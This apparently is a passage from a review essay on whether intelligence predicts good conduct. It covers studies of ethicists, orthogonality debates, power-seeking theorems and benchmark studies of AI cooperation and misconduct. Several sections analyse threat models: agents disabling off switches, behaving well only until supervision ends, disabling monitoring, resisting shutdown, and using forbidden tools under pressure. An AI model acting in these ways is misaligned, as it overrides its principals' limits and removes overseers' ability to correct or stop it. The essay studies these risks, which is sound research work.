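This calculation assumes that ability affects conduct only through reasoning, and that no third factor affects both reasoning and conduct. Both assumptions are doubtful. If schooling improves both P-scores and behaviour, for example, the product overstates what reasoning contributes. Measurement error makes the product too low, because a noisy test of reasoning makes both links look weaker than they are. Correcting for a reliability of 0.75 would raise the middle figure from 0.12 to 0.12/0.75, or 0.16.

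Intelligence can also affect conduct without any moral reasoning, for instance through patience or good job prospects, so the total correlation could be larger than the table suggests. The economists Bradley Ruffle and Yossef Tobol tested the link between ability and honesty directly by having Israeli soldiers roll a die in private and report the result. Soldiers could leave their base half an hour earlier for each point they reported. Those with higher scores on the army's entrance tests were more honest on average. They may have had stronger principles or thought harder about how suspicious a reported six would look.

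### Whether ethics professors behave better

If moral reasoning had a large effect on conduct, we would expect to see it in people who reason about morality for a living. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) bring together their studies of professional ethicists, most of which compare them with philosophers in other fields. They counted unpaid conference fees and abandoned coffee cups, checked voting registers, and sent professors emails that appeared to come from undergraduates. They also surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014, *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*).

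| Conduct | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replied to a student's email | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Said they had given at least 3% of income to charity | 66% | 42% | 63% |
| Said they were registered organ donors | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Said they had recently given blood, if eligible | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| Said they had eaten a mammal's meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |

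The groups differed clearly only in the charity result, where the other philosophers stood out. A direct test of generosity did not confirm this difference. Schwitzgebel and Rust promised half of the people they surveyed to donate $10 to charity for each reply. The offer made no difference to ethicists, 59% of whom replied either way, but raised the other philosophers' response rate from 59% to 67%.

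Across 17 measures, ethicists broke the relevant norm in 20.8% of 8,477 observations, and other philosophers in 21.1% of 9,568. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.5 percentage points fewer violations among ethicists to 0.8 points more. When each measure is weighted equally, the rates are 30.1% for ethicists and 31.0% for other philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Rust call the collection a hodge-podge. It does not cover how people treat their children, for example, and the library data show that ethics books are missing but not who took them. Most of the norms are also minor, which is partly why Schwitzgebel compiled the figures on Nazi philosophers.

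Professors in all these groups are presumably much more intelligent than the average person, so the comparison tests expertise in ethics, not intelligence. Studying ethics might still improve behaviour, because people who struggle to behave well might be more drawn to the subject and the training might bring them up to the level of their colleagues. But there is no direct evidence of this. *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013) treats the results as an initial challenge to the view that explicit reasoning has much influence on moral behaviour.

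Ethicists do seem to reach different conclusions from other people. In the American survey, 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of other professors. Ethicists were also somewhat more likely to say they ate no such meat in a typical week (27%, compared with 20% of other philosophers and 14% of other professors). But about 73% of ethicists reported eating some, so about a third or more must have both disapproved of eating it regularly and eaten it in a typical week.

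*The moral behavior of ethics professors* (Schönegger and Wagner, 2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and also found that ethicists behaved no better overall. Unlike in the American survey, ethicists and other philosophers were more lenient than other professors on some issues. Vegetarianism was again the exception, and the German-speaking ethicists reported better conduct as well as stricter views. Reasoning may matter more when philosophers have strong arguments against a common habit, such as eating meat, than for duties everybody already accepts, such as answering emails.

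### Understanding without motivation

The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that intelligence and morality are more closely connected than these correlations indicate. Dung describes his hypothesis that learning about the world and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. For instance, a child who learns to predict other people must learn what hurts them and what they consider a broken promise. If so, a system with high general intelligence would normally respond to moral considerations too, and it would be hard to remove this responsiveness without damaging the system's other abilities. Railton does not claim that an intelligent but immoral system is impossible. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths have cognitive deficits, but this is weak evidence for such a close connection because psychopathy and intelligence are barely correlated.

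Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a superintelligence should be able to ask whether its goals are sensible, as humans can, and should then recognise that making as many paperclips as possible is not worthwhile.

Dung replies that this concerns ability, while the orthogonality thesis concerns a system's goals. A superintelligence might give the best available answers to moral questions, and write excellent ethics papers, without being motivated to act on those answers. It could reconsider its goals but would usually have no reason to change them. Dung gives the example of a footballer who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting that, he might join the other side, so changing his goal would be a mistake judged by the goal he has now.

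If being "responsive" to moral considerations means noticing them, Dung's reply works, because an agent can notice suffering without caring about it. If it means being moved by them, Railton's hypothesis comes close to what Dung says critics must prove, which is that an agent needs certain final goals to learn certain abilities. But a few correlations in humans can't establish that, and neither can the observation that clever people usually have some moral concern, since nearly everyone does.

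People do sometimes revise goals that seem final, as when someone loses a religious faith. Dung's first answer is that a human's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not revise. This preserves the argument but leaves out most of what people live for, including the moral commitments at issue. Dung's second, stronger answer is that researchers can train an AI system to pursue nearly any reward, however pointless. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement, in which they become better at earning a reward that their designers specify, and some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely because that collected points. Dung accepts that it is an open question whether such varied rewards could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

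Moral internalism, a position in philosophy, would link moral understanding to motivation. Its strong form holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something must have some motivation to do it. Olle Häggström, whose argument Dung discusses, adds the premises that there are objective moral truths and that we can know them, and concludes that a superintelligence would know them and be moved by them.

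The premises have substantial support among specialists in the foundations of ethics. In a 2020 survey, 65% of them accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

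Dung's main answer is that strong internalism, even if true, offers no protection. An amoralist is a person who can explain what morality requires but feels no pull to do it. Internalists do not usually deny that someone could talk and act this way. They deny that the person is making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because the person uses words like "ought" only to report what other people call wrong. An AI system could therefore say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone. Internalism would imply only that the system had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

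Weaker forms of internalism offer even less protection. Some versions apply only to agents who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might not meet that condition. Many also allow other motives to outweigh the moral one. For example, ethicists who eat meat despite disapproving of it may well be sincere and feel some reluctance, but not enough to stop them.

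## Whether the human causes apply to AI agents

If moral understanding adds only a little to good conduct, most of the link between intelligence and good behaviour must have other causes. We need to know what they are, because a correlation carries over to a new population only if its cause does. For example, taller schoolchildren read better because they are older. Height no longer goes with age among adults, so we shouldn't expect taller adults to read better.

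Two people arguing online about the orthogonality thesis came close to this point. One noted that people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes, and thought defenders of the thesis had ignored this evidence. The other answered that large rockets such as the Saturn V also blow up less often than small ones, but nobody should trust a hastily built rocket a hundred times larger. The first replied that large rockets are probably safer because their builders test them more, since an explosion would cost more, whereas nobody tests clever brains more than others. The first person concluded that anyone who expects intelligence and goals to be independent in machines should explain why they don't seem to be independent in people.

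The rocket comparison is sound, because the giant rocket would lack the testing that makes other large rockets safe. The demand for an explanation is also fair, but the human evidence suggests several. Clever people may think further ahead, control themselves better, have better lawful options, and have more to fear from getting caught. Like nearly everyone else, they also have social emotions and deal mostly with people of roughly equal power. These shared conditions can't explain why clever people behave better than others, but cleverness might have quite different effects without them.

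Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways intelligence might lead to kindness. An agent might help people because helping benefits the agent. It might have a lasting benevolent disposition, which would keep it helpful even when helping no longer benefited it. Or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that these mechanisms are either insufficient or unlikely to operate in a highly intelligent AI system unless its designers deliberately provide for them.

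Most of the human causes work by making good conduct serve a person's own interests. LessWrong's *Benevolence* (2012), an encyclopedia-style entry that Fox helped to write, adds the wish for a good reputation. It argues that such motives would make an AI system benevolent only while humans had roughly as much power as the system, because a much more intelligent system would not care about human rewards and punishments.

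### Cooperation with a weaker party

In repeated games, an agent does better by cooperating when its partner can retaliate and the future matters enough. Suppose an agent defects against a partner that may be too weak to retaliate. With probability q, the partner can retaliate, both players defect from then on, and the agent earns P in each round. Otherwise, the agent can exploit the partner indefinitely and earns T in each round.

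An agent that always cooperates expects R/(1 − δ). An agent that defects from the start expects

T + δ[qP + (1 − q)T]/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good if

δq ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. At δ = 0.9, cooperating earns 30 units. Against a partner who is certain to retaliate, δq is 0.9 and defecting earns only 14 units. If the partner has an even chance of being able to retaliate, δq falls to 0.45 and defecting earns 32 units, so a selfish agent does better by defecting.

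The table shows how many units the agent gains by cooperating instead of defecting, for a short-sighted agent and a far-sighted one:

| Chance that the partner can retaliate (q) | Short-sighted agent (δ = 0.6) | Far-sighted agent (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +16 |
| 0.5 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.25 | −3.5 | −11 |

Here δ measures how much weight the agent gives to later rounds. Giving them more weight makes it more attractive both to cooperate with an equal and to exploit a weak partner. The Warwick experiments could show only the effect on cooperation, because every partner in them could retaliate.

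A capable agent could also try to change q, for example by disabling an off switch. If the far-sighted agent in the table could reduce q from 1 to 0.25, its maximum earnings would rise from 30 to 41 units, so it would give up as many as 11 units to weaken its partner. A selfish agent could therefore cooperate with people for years and still have a reason to take away their ability to punish it.

However, people may not need to be nearly equal to an AI agent. With the Warwick payoffs, which offer little extra for defecting, the threshold is only 0.08. At δ = 0.75, an 11% chance of retaliation is enough to deter defection. A person can be much less intelligent than an AI agent and still control its electricity, computers or access to money. The danger is greatest when the agent could take a lot at once. If T were 50 in the first example instead of 5, the threshold would be 0.96, and at δ =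 0.9 even certain retaliation would not be enough.

Others can also retaliate on a victim's behalf. A frail shopkeeper can safely serve strong customers because the police and the courts would respond to a robbery. Foresight Institute's *evolving altruism* makes a similar point about AI systems beyond human control. It argues that people who expect such systems to compete as ruthlessly as animals forget that intelligent creatures can organise incentives that solve some of the worst problems of simple evolution.

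But agents that build such institutions may not extend them to everyone. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* makes this objection to the economist Scott Sumner, who thinks more intelligent agents tend to be more ethical. It gives at least a 90% chance that cooperative agents will dominate the world, but expresses much less confidence that they will cooperate with humans. Its example is factory-farmed chickens, where most people seem to know about the ethical concerns but respond mainly to cost. Growing wealth seems to have improved the treatment of animals a little, but growing intelligence does not seem to have done so.

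Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports that Fox used horses to make the same point in a talk, and replies that the animal rights movement is gaining influence. The reply is fair, but horses have not become any better at retaliating. If people now treat horses better, the cause must be something like sympathy or principle, which would protect humans from a stronger AI agent only if that agent had something similar.

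### Self-control, prospects and detection

More intelligent people had fewer lapses in the repeated games. AI agents can also lapse, for example by losing track of an instruction halfway through a long task, though not because of anger or alcohol. If more capable agents make fewer such mistakes, they should do less accidental harm. The drop in lapses may be the part of the human pattern most likely to apply to AI agents.

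Self-control improves conduct only when a person's considered goals are better than their impulses. This is true of most people, since few of them plan to assault anyone. Better self-control would be dangerous in an agent with a harmful goal. Suppose such an agent must behave well in ten tests before its developers stop supervising it. If it has a 20% chance of misbehaving in each test, it has an 89% chance of giving itself away. If greater capability reduces the chance per test to 1%, the overall chance falls to about 10%.

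Good lawful prospects restrain people by giving them something to lose. An AI agent has no salary or career, but it might have an equivalent. If its goal is to finish its users' tasks, greater capability makes honest work more likely to succeed and so gives it less reason to cheat, much as a good salary gives a person less reason to steal. Other goals don't offer this protection. An agent that always wants more computing power can still gain by theft, however much it can earn. An agent that expects a newer model to replace it next month also has little to lose by breaking the rules.

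The risk of detection could restrain AI agents more than it restrains people. Developers can record what an agent does, run the same test thousands of times and retrain the model if it fails. Copies of a model also tend to share its dispositions, so catching one can expose the rest. If each of 1,000 violations independently had a 1% chance of discovery, developers would be more than 99.9% likely to discover at least one.

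This protects against habitual misconduct but much less against a single decisive act. One violation with a 1% chance of discovery will probably succeed, and if it disables the monitoring, discovery may come too late. More capable agents may also be better at recognising tests, just as more intelligent offenders seem better at avoiding arrest.

Deterrence also requires that an agent be worse off if it is caught. Retraining and shutdown would prevent an agent from achieving most goals, so they could work as punishments even if the agent had no emotions. But an agent with a reason to avoid shutdown could either behave well or resist, and its choice depends on which is more likely to succeed. Most human offenders have no hope of fighting off the police, but an agent with greater power might have better odds.

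### What models learn from human writing

Guilt, sympathy and shame restrain people even when they could get away with something. Nearly everyone has these emotions, so they are easy to overlook in a comparison of more and less intelligent people. AI agents did not evolve in families or grow up among children, but most current agents run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of human writing. These models might therefore pick up some human dispositions without the underlying biology.

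*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes the strongest version of this case, based on its claim that intelligence and values evolved together. An animal that dislikes bitter berries can avoid poison without working out what the poison would do to it. Values also direct attention. The paper estimates that a chess game has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences of moves, and the real world has far more possibilities. No agent can consider them all, so it needs some sense of what matters before it starts. The paper concludes that an agent devoted to a single goal, such as making paperclips, could not cope with the real world.

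That conclusion goes too far. Chess programs also ignore nearly all possible sequences of moves and examine only those that look promising for winning. They play far better than people, with no goal besides winning. An intelligent agent needs some way to tell what is relevant to its goals, but this doesn't require concern for other people. The paper also argues that no agent could list and remove every possible obstacle to its goal, from termites to earthquakes. This is true, but human conquerors gained power without making such a list.

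The claim about human writing is more promising. A language model learns to predict how a text will continue. After the words "Killing innocent people is", it is much more likely to produce "wrong" than "a type of motor sport". The paper argues that models absorb human values in this way as they learn facts and reasoning. A model designing a paperclip factory would not propose human flesh as a raw material, because almost nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step. The paper predicts, as LeCun and Zador do, that AI systems will have no desire for dominance, and it adds that developers and users select them for usefulness. It describes models that flatter their users and confirm unhealthy beliefs as a greater concern.

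These two claims are in tension. If writing can transmit human decency, it can presumably transmit ambition and rivalry too, since people often write about both. Crime novels, court reports and histories contain many plans for murder and embezzlement, though the paper considers it highly unlikely that the training texts contain any. To predict all of this text well, a model has to learn how both a swindler and a nurse would continue a conversation. Human writing therefore gives a model a range of dispositions to imitate. The ones it shows will depend on its instructions and on later training, in which developers reward some responses over others.

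AI models might learn the human correlation between intelligence and cooperation from human writing. If careful, expert writing tends to come from people who also express decent attitudes, a model that learns to write like an expert may learn those attitudes too. More capable models would then behave better partly because more intelligent people do. This effect would probably weaken if developers relied more on rewarding agents for completing tasks, because such training reinforces whatever works, whether or not an expert would do it.

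There is some informal evidence that models understand the unstated limits of an instruction. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model said it would not, explaining that its aim was to save lives and reduce suffering. It did better than the machines in many older thought experiments, which follow instructions literally, but an answer to a question is weak evidence of what an agent would do when it had something to gain.

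*Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is much more pessimistic about training. It argues that current methods could give a superintelligence any of a huge range of final goals, and that researchers can neither predict nor shape those goals well. Such a system could be dangerous simply because it is indifferent to people. Arguments about training data cannot settle this disagreement, so researchers need to measure how models behave, including when good conduct is not rewarded.

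An agent might also come to care about people after training. People sometimes start helping others for their own advantage and later value it for its own sake. A LessWrong entry associates this change with Immanuel Kant. According to both the entry and Dung, a powerful AI system would usually keep the goals it already has. Cannon objects that people and even existing computer programs have competing goals, whose influence changes with the situation. He may be right that an AI system's goals could shift, but they would not necessarily shift towards benevolence.

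### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to prove that most goals would give an agent a reason to seek power. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They defined power as the average ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and asked what an agent would do if it always acted optimally for its rewards.

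The video game Pac-Man illustrates the argument. Suppose the game can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he reaches a cherry, or he reaches an apple. There are six ways to assign 10, 5 and 0 points to these endings. Death is worth the most in two of them, and a fruit is worth the most in the other four. Most of these possible goals therefore give Pac-Man a reason to stay alive, because he is alive in two of the three endings.

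Turner and colleagues proved general versions of this result. If the options after one action include a copy of all the options after another, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the action with more options. Shutdown usually leaves an agent with only one state, so for most arrangements, the agent does better in the long run by avoiding it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the agent doesn't have to act perfectly. A similar tendency appears in any decision-maker that a change of settings can redirect from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one.

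These proofs count possible goals. They do not show how likely developers are to produce each goal, or that an agent would harm anyone to keep its options open. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense. They also acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but think that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. Turner and Tadepalli add that the rewards used in training need not become the trained agent's goals.

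### Objections to the theorems

Thorstad argues that even if power is useful for an AI agent's goals, much more is needed to show that the agent would disempower humanity. The agent may not pursue power, because it may have other goals as well. Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An agent that does seek power may also seek far less than it would need to take over the world. For example, it could resist shutdown so that it can go on helping people.

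Thorstad also questions the method of counting possible goals. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, and in which it only does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorems imply that most arrangements of rewards favour entering it, so developers could make agents safe just by adding more states. If a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland as roughly the same as shutdown, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

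Thorstad's final objection is that values an agent might have had do not affect its behaviour. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and swapping the two numbers would turn him into a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would create many more ways of assigning values that favour crime, but it would not make him more likely to commit a crime. Neither his upbringing nor an AI agent's training sets values at random.

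This is a strong objection to treating the theorems as forecasts, but it doesn't show that training will succeed. Thorstad assumes that a superintelligent agent would have at least a fair capacity for moral learning and would use it to form its goals. An agent could instead learn what people value without adopting those values. In that case, the theorems still explain why mistakes in training could be dangerous, since a wide range of wrong goals would give an agent reason to avoid shutdown.

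In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also examined agents with randomly selected desires and found that they would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance and that preserve their desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also found a tendency to keep options open, but argued that disempowering humans might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

### When more power is worth having

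Tarsney avoids some of the special assumptions in Turner's models. In his analysis, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or bring them about with a wider range of probabilities. Suppose we know nothing about an agent's goals except that it does not value all outcomes equally. If a new position allows everything the old one did and more, the agent is more likely to choose the new one. If the range expands in every direction, the agent will choose the new position with probability 1.

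But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then it may be impossible to say which position an agent would prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

| Agent's goal | Chance of success if it rules out one outcome | Chance of success if it boosts one outcome |
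|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| Achieve one good outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent prefers the first position if it is easy to please and the second if it is hard to please. Ranking the two positions by power therefore cannot predict which one an agent will choose if its goals are completely unknown.

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. No agent of the kind Tarsney describes would prefer any other position to it, and many would take large risks to get it. Nearly absolute power would be almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be most informative about agents that have a good chance of gaining such power. It may reveal little about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power, and where seeking power is risky and can mean giving up a quiet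 private life.

Tarsney leaves open whether AI agents will have goals that resemble random ones. He also notes that an agent might be averse to seeking power, although if we know nothing about its goals, we have no more reason to expect aversion than attraction. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. If each member of a group would happily accept whatever pizza toppings any other member suggested, each has complete power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

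### Which premises human data can inform

Human data are most useful for judging the inference from "power would help this agent" to "this agent will seek power". Money and influence are useful to almost everyone, yet most people pursue them only within limits, and more intelligent people show no clear sign of a stronger desire to dominate. This supports Thorstad's point that agents have to weigh useful things against their other goals. It also counts against any version of instrumental convergence that predicts that every intelligent agent will behave ruthlessly.

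The evidence is much weaker for extreme power. Thorstad thinks most people would find world domination unappealing, not just unrealistic, but hardly anyone has had to decide whether to accept it. In an experiment by Bendahan and colleagues, leaders with more power over their followers were more likely to enrich themselves at the followers' expense. People's restraint in ordinary life may therefore be a poor guide to what they would do with much greater power.

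Nearly all the human findings also come from the kind of world in which Tarsney's analysis predicts little. A near-zero correlation between intelligence and the desire for power is therefore compatible with that analysis, and doesn't show that a very capable agent would turn down near-absolute power. Historical coups and wars between rival rulers don't resolve the question either. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* attributes them to an inherited instinct for dominance, but a would-be emperor also has an unusually good chance of gaining unusually great power, which could be tempting even without that instinct.

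Human data is least informative about the goals that training produces. Studies of people can show how agents with broadly human motives respond to opportunities and punishments, but not how often a training method will produce such motives. A developer could learn more about that by training many models in different ways and comparing their behavior.

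## Capability and conduct across AI models

Comparing AI models with one another avoids the main weakness of the argument from clever people, which is the assumption that whatever restrains a person would also restrain a machine. Researchers can give several models the same task and check whether the more capable ones misbehave more or less often. They can also run the same situation hundreds of times from a fresh start, or retrain one copy of a model and leave another alone, which psychologists can't do with people.

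### Models as research subjects

Most of these studies include between six and a few dozen models, while the Swedish study of giving and voting covered 1.2 million men. Thousands of test runs can measure each of ten models precisely, but a correlation across those models still has a sample size of ten.

AI models are not independent cases, because developers reuse data and training methods, so models come in families that tend to behave alike. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models realistic computer tasks with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In one task, a model could cover a budget shortfall by taking another team's credits without approval. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models from Google accounted for 57 of those. With only ten models, the correlation between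 capability and misconduct depends heavily on where those two rank in capability.

Developers also decide how much effort to put into training their models to behave well, so a correlation across models partly measures developers' priorities. Suppose one developer's three models score 50, 60 and 70 on capability and 60, 55 and 50 on safety, while a more careful developer's models score 70, 80 and 90 on capability and 90, 85 and 80 on safety. Safety falls as capability rises within each developer's models, but the correlation across all six models is +0.58.

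### General capability in models

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people do on mental tests. Researchers can summarise what the benchmarks share in a single score, usually the weighted combination of results that captures the most variation among models. This general factor of capability is calculated much like g, but it has different causes. Newer models are usually built with more computing power, more data and better methods, which raises their scores on nearly everything at once. Developers can also train directly for the skills that a benchmark tests. The factor's strength also depends on the sample. It will look very strong in a set that runs from small old models to the latest large ones, and weaker among ten leading models from the same year.

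Many studies use a simpler stand-in for intelligence. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) averaged scores on MMLU and GPQA, two sets of exam-style questions. Others use ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Neither is a good measure of the ability to plan and reach goals, which is what Bostrom meant by intelligence.

*Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, was an early attempt to settle with data whether more intelligent agents are safer. It described the argument that they should be, because more intelligent people cooperate more, and correlated models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability. Scores on many of the benchmarks rose with capability, but that can happen because a safety benchmark is really measuring knowledge, much as tests of moral reasoning partly measure verbal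 ability in people.

One example Wang and colleagues found is R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels them safe or unsafe. Accuracy on R-Judge correlated with MMLU scores at 0.71, but the benchmark tests whether a model recognises misconduct by others, not whether it behaves well itself. Incompetence can also make a model look safe. On AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, a model that tries and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest of 18 models on GPQA, had the best AgentHarm safety score.

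### Games between models

The first clear results on cooperation came from "reasoning" models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models from four developers play one-shot games, with 100 trials of each. In the public goods game, the money in the pot doubled before four players shared it.

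| Model | Reasoning | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 95% | 96% |
| o1 | Yes | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Yes | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | Yes | 96% | 93% |

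Reasoning reduced cooperation in every model family, but the drop ranged from 3 to 98 percentage points. In the larger collections of human experiments, making people deliberate has had little or no effect, so the drops in the OpenAI and Google models are far larger than any seen in people. Cooperation depended as much on the developer as on reasoning, since Claude almost always cooperated even when it reasoned and DeepSeek-V3 rarely did even without reasoning.

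Li and Shirado also ran ten-round public goods games in groups of four. All-GPT-4o groups earned about five times as much as all-o1 groups. This looks like the reverse of the Warwick experiments, in which more intelligent students sustained cooperation better. However, the researchers told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, so the models had less reason to protect a long partnership.

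Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar gap in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and in each round every copy received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. Copies could also join a group whose members were able to reward and punish one another. The non-reasoning model Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, and the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

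o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the low reasoning setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, so more reasoning does not always make models more selfish. But groups of its copies earned less at the high setting than at the low one. The number of punishments they gave for each reward rose from 0.22 to 0.88, and every punishment took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target.

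By 2026, the gap in cooperation between reasoning and non-reasoning models had largely closed in one-shot games, because nearly all the newer models defected. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas and told each to maximise its own points. Five followed this instruction well, defecting almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

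The researchers then changed the rules so that models could benefit from cooperating. The table shows the average share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved.

| Rule | Share of the gain achieved |
|---|---|
| One-shot game, no change | 7% |
| New partner each round, with a record of the partner's past choices | 23% to 32% |
| Same partner, repeated game | 59% |
| Players can let a mediator choose for them | 70% |
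| Players can agree on payments that depend on their choices | 80% |

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs were T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, and the game continued after each round with a probability of 0.8. That is well above the 0.5 threshold at which two selfish players can sustain cooperation, and above the stricter threshold of 0.67. GPT-4o, the model most willing to cooperate when it gained nothing, did worst when cooperation was in its own interest. It achieved 50% of the possible gain in repeated games, compared with 59% to 65% for the Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 models. With a mediator, it achieved 24%, compared with their 76% to 87%. Six models are too few to establish a trend, but these resemble the more intelligent students at Warwick, who cooperated when it served them and showed no sign of being kinder.

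More capable agents also tend to have longer memories, and memory can undermine cooperation. In *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), copies of seven models played the same partners for up to 500 rounds. The researchers varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew beyond a few rounds. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, cooperated 92% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see two past rounds, but 21% when it could see 80.

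When Liu and colleagues replaced the real history with an equally long invented record of cooperation, cooperation largely recovered. The earlier drop was therefore a response to old defections, and not only an effect of long texts. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more however much of the history the models received, and the models' written reasoning referred to the future more often.

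### Help that costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) studied cooperation without the incentive to defect that players have in a prisoner's dilemma. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to finish their tasks. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the researchers told every copy to maximise the group's total revenue.

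Across eight models, capability (the LMArena rating) correlated at 0.16 with the share of the best possible result that the group achieved. A positive sign here means that more capable models did better. The result is compatible with almost anything. To find its margin of error, we convert r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. For r = 0.16 and n = 8, z is 0.161 and the standard error is 0.447. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives −0.715 to 1.038, and converting back gives a 95% interval for r of −0.61 to 0.78. The true relation could be strongly negative or strongly positive. With eight models, a correlation has to exceed 0.7 in either direction before it is statistically significant.

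The outcome also depends on both willingness to help and skill at the task. Yadav and colleagues separated the two by automating half of the exchange. To measure cooperation, they automated all requests, so a model only had to answer them and submit finished tasks. To measure competence, they automated all answers to requests.

| Model | Ordinary version | Cooperation | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
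| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

The last two columns correlate at about −0.17, the opposite sign from the headline result and just as uncertain. A much clearer pattern is that the four OpenAI models have the four lowest cooperation scores. Unwillingness may not explain all of this. In the ordinary version, o3-mini sent nearly 95 useful pieces for every 100 requests, so its sharp drop when the system made the requests may have had another cause, such as trouble handling so many at once.

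### Forbidden tools, blackmail and deception

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested whether agents would use a dangerous tool to finish a job. The researchers gave each of 12 models a safe tool and a forbidden one, and warned it of the harm the forbidden one would do. The safe tool always returned an error. To add pressure, the researchers sent increasingly urgent messages about matters such as deadlines, money or the agent's own replacement. On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 19% of scenarios without pressure and 47% with it. Under pressure, the rates ranged from 10.5% for o3 to 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

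When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models gave the correct answer, "no", more than 99% of the time. They knew the rule but broke it, like the ethicists who condemned eating meat and ate it anyway. When the researchers gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names but left the warnings unchanged, o4-mini's rate of using them rose from 16% to 59%.

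Sehwag and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.10 between LMArena ratings and safety, which they define as 100 minus the rate of misconduct. By that definition, more capable models tended to be slightly safer. The caption of their graph calls it a correlation with misconduct, which would mean the opposite. With only 12 models, a correlation of 0.10 in either direction is hard to distinguish from zero.

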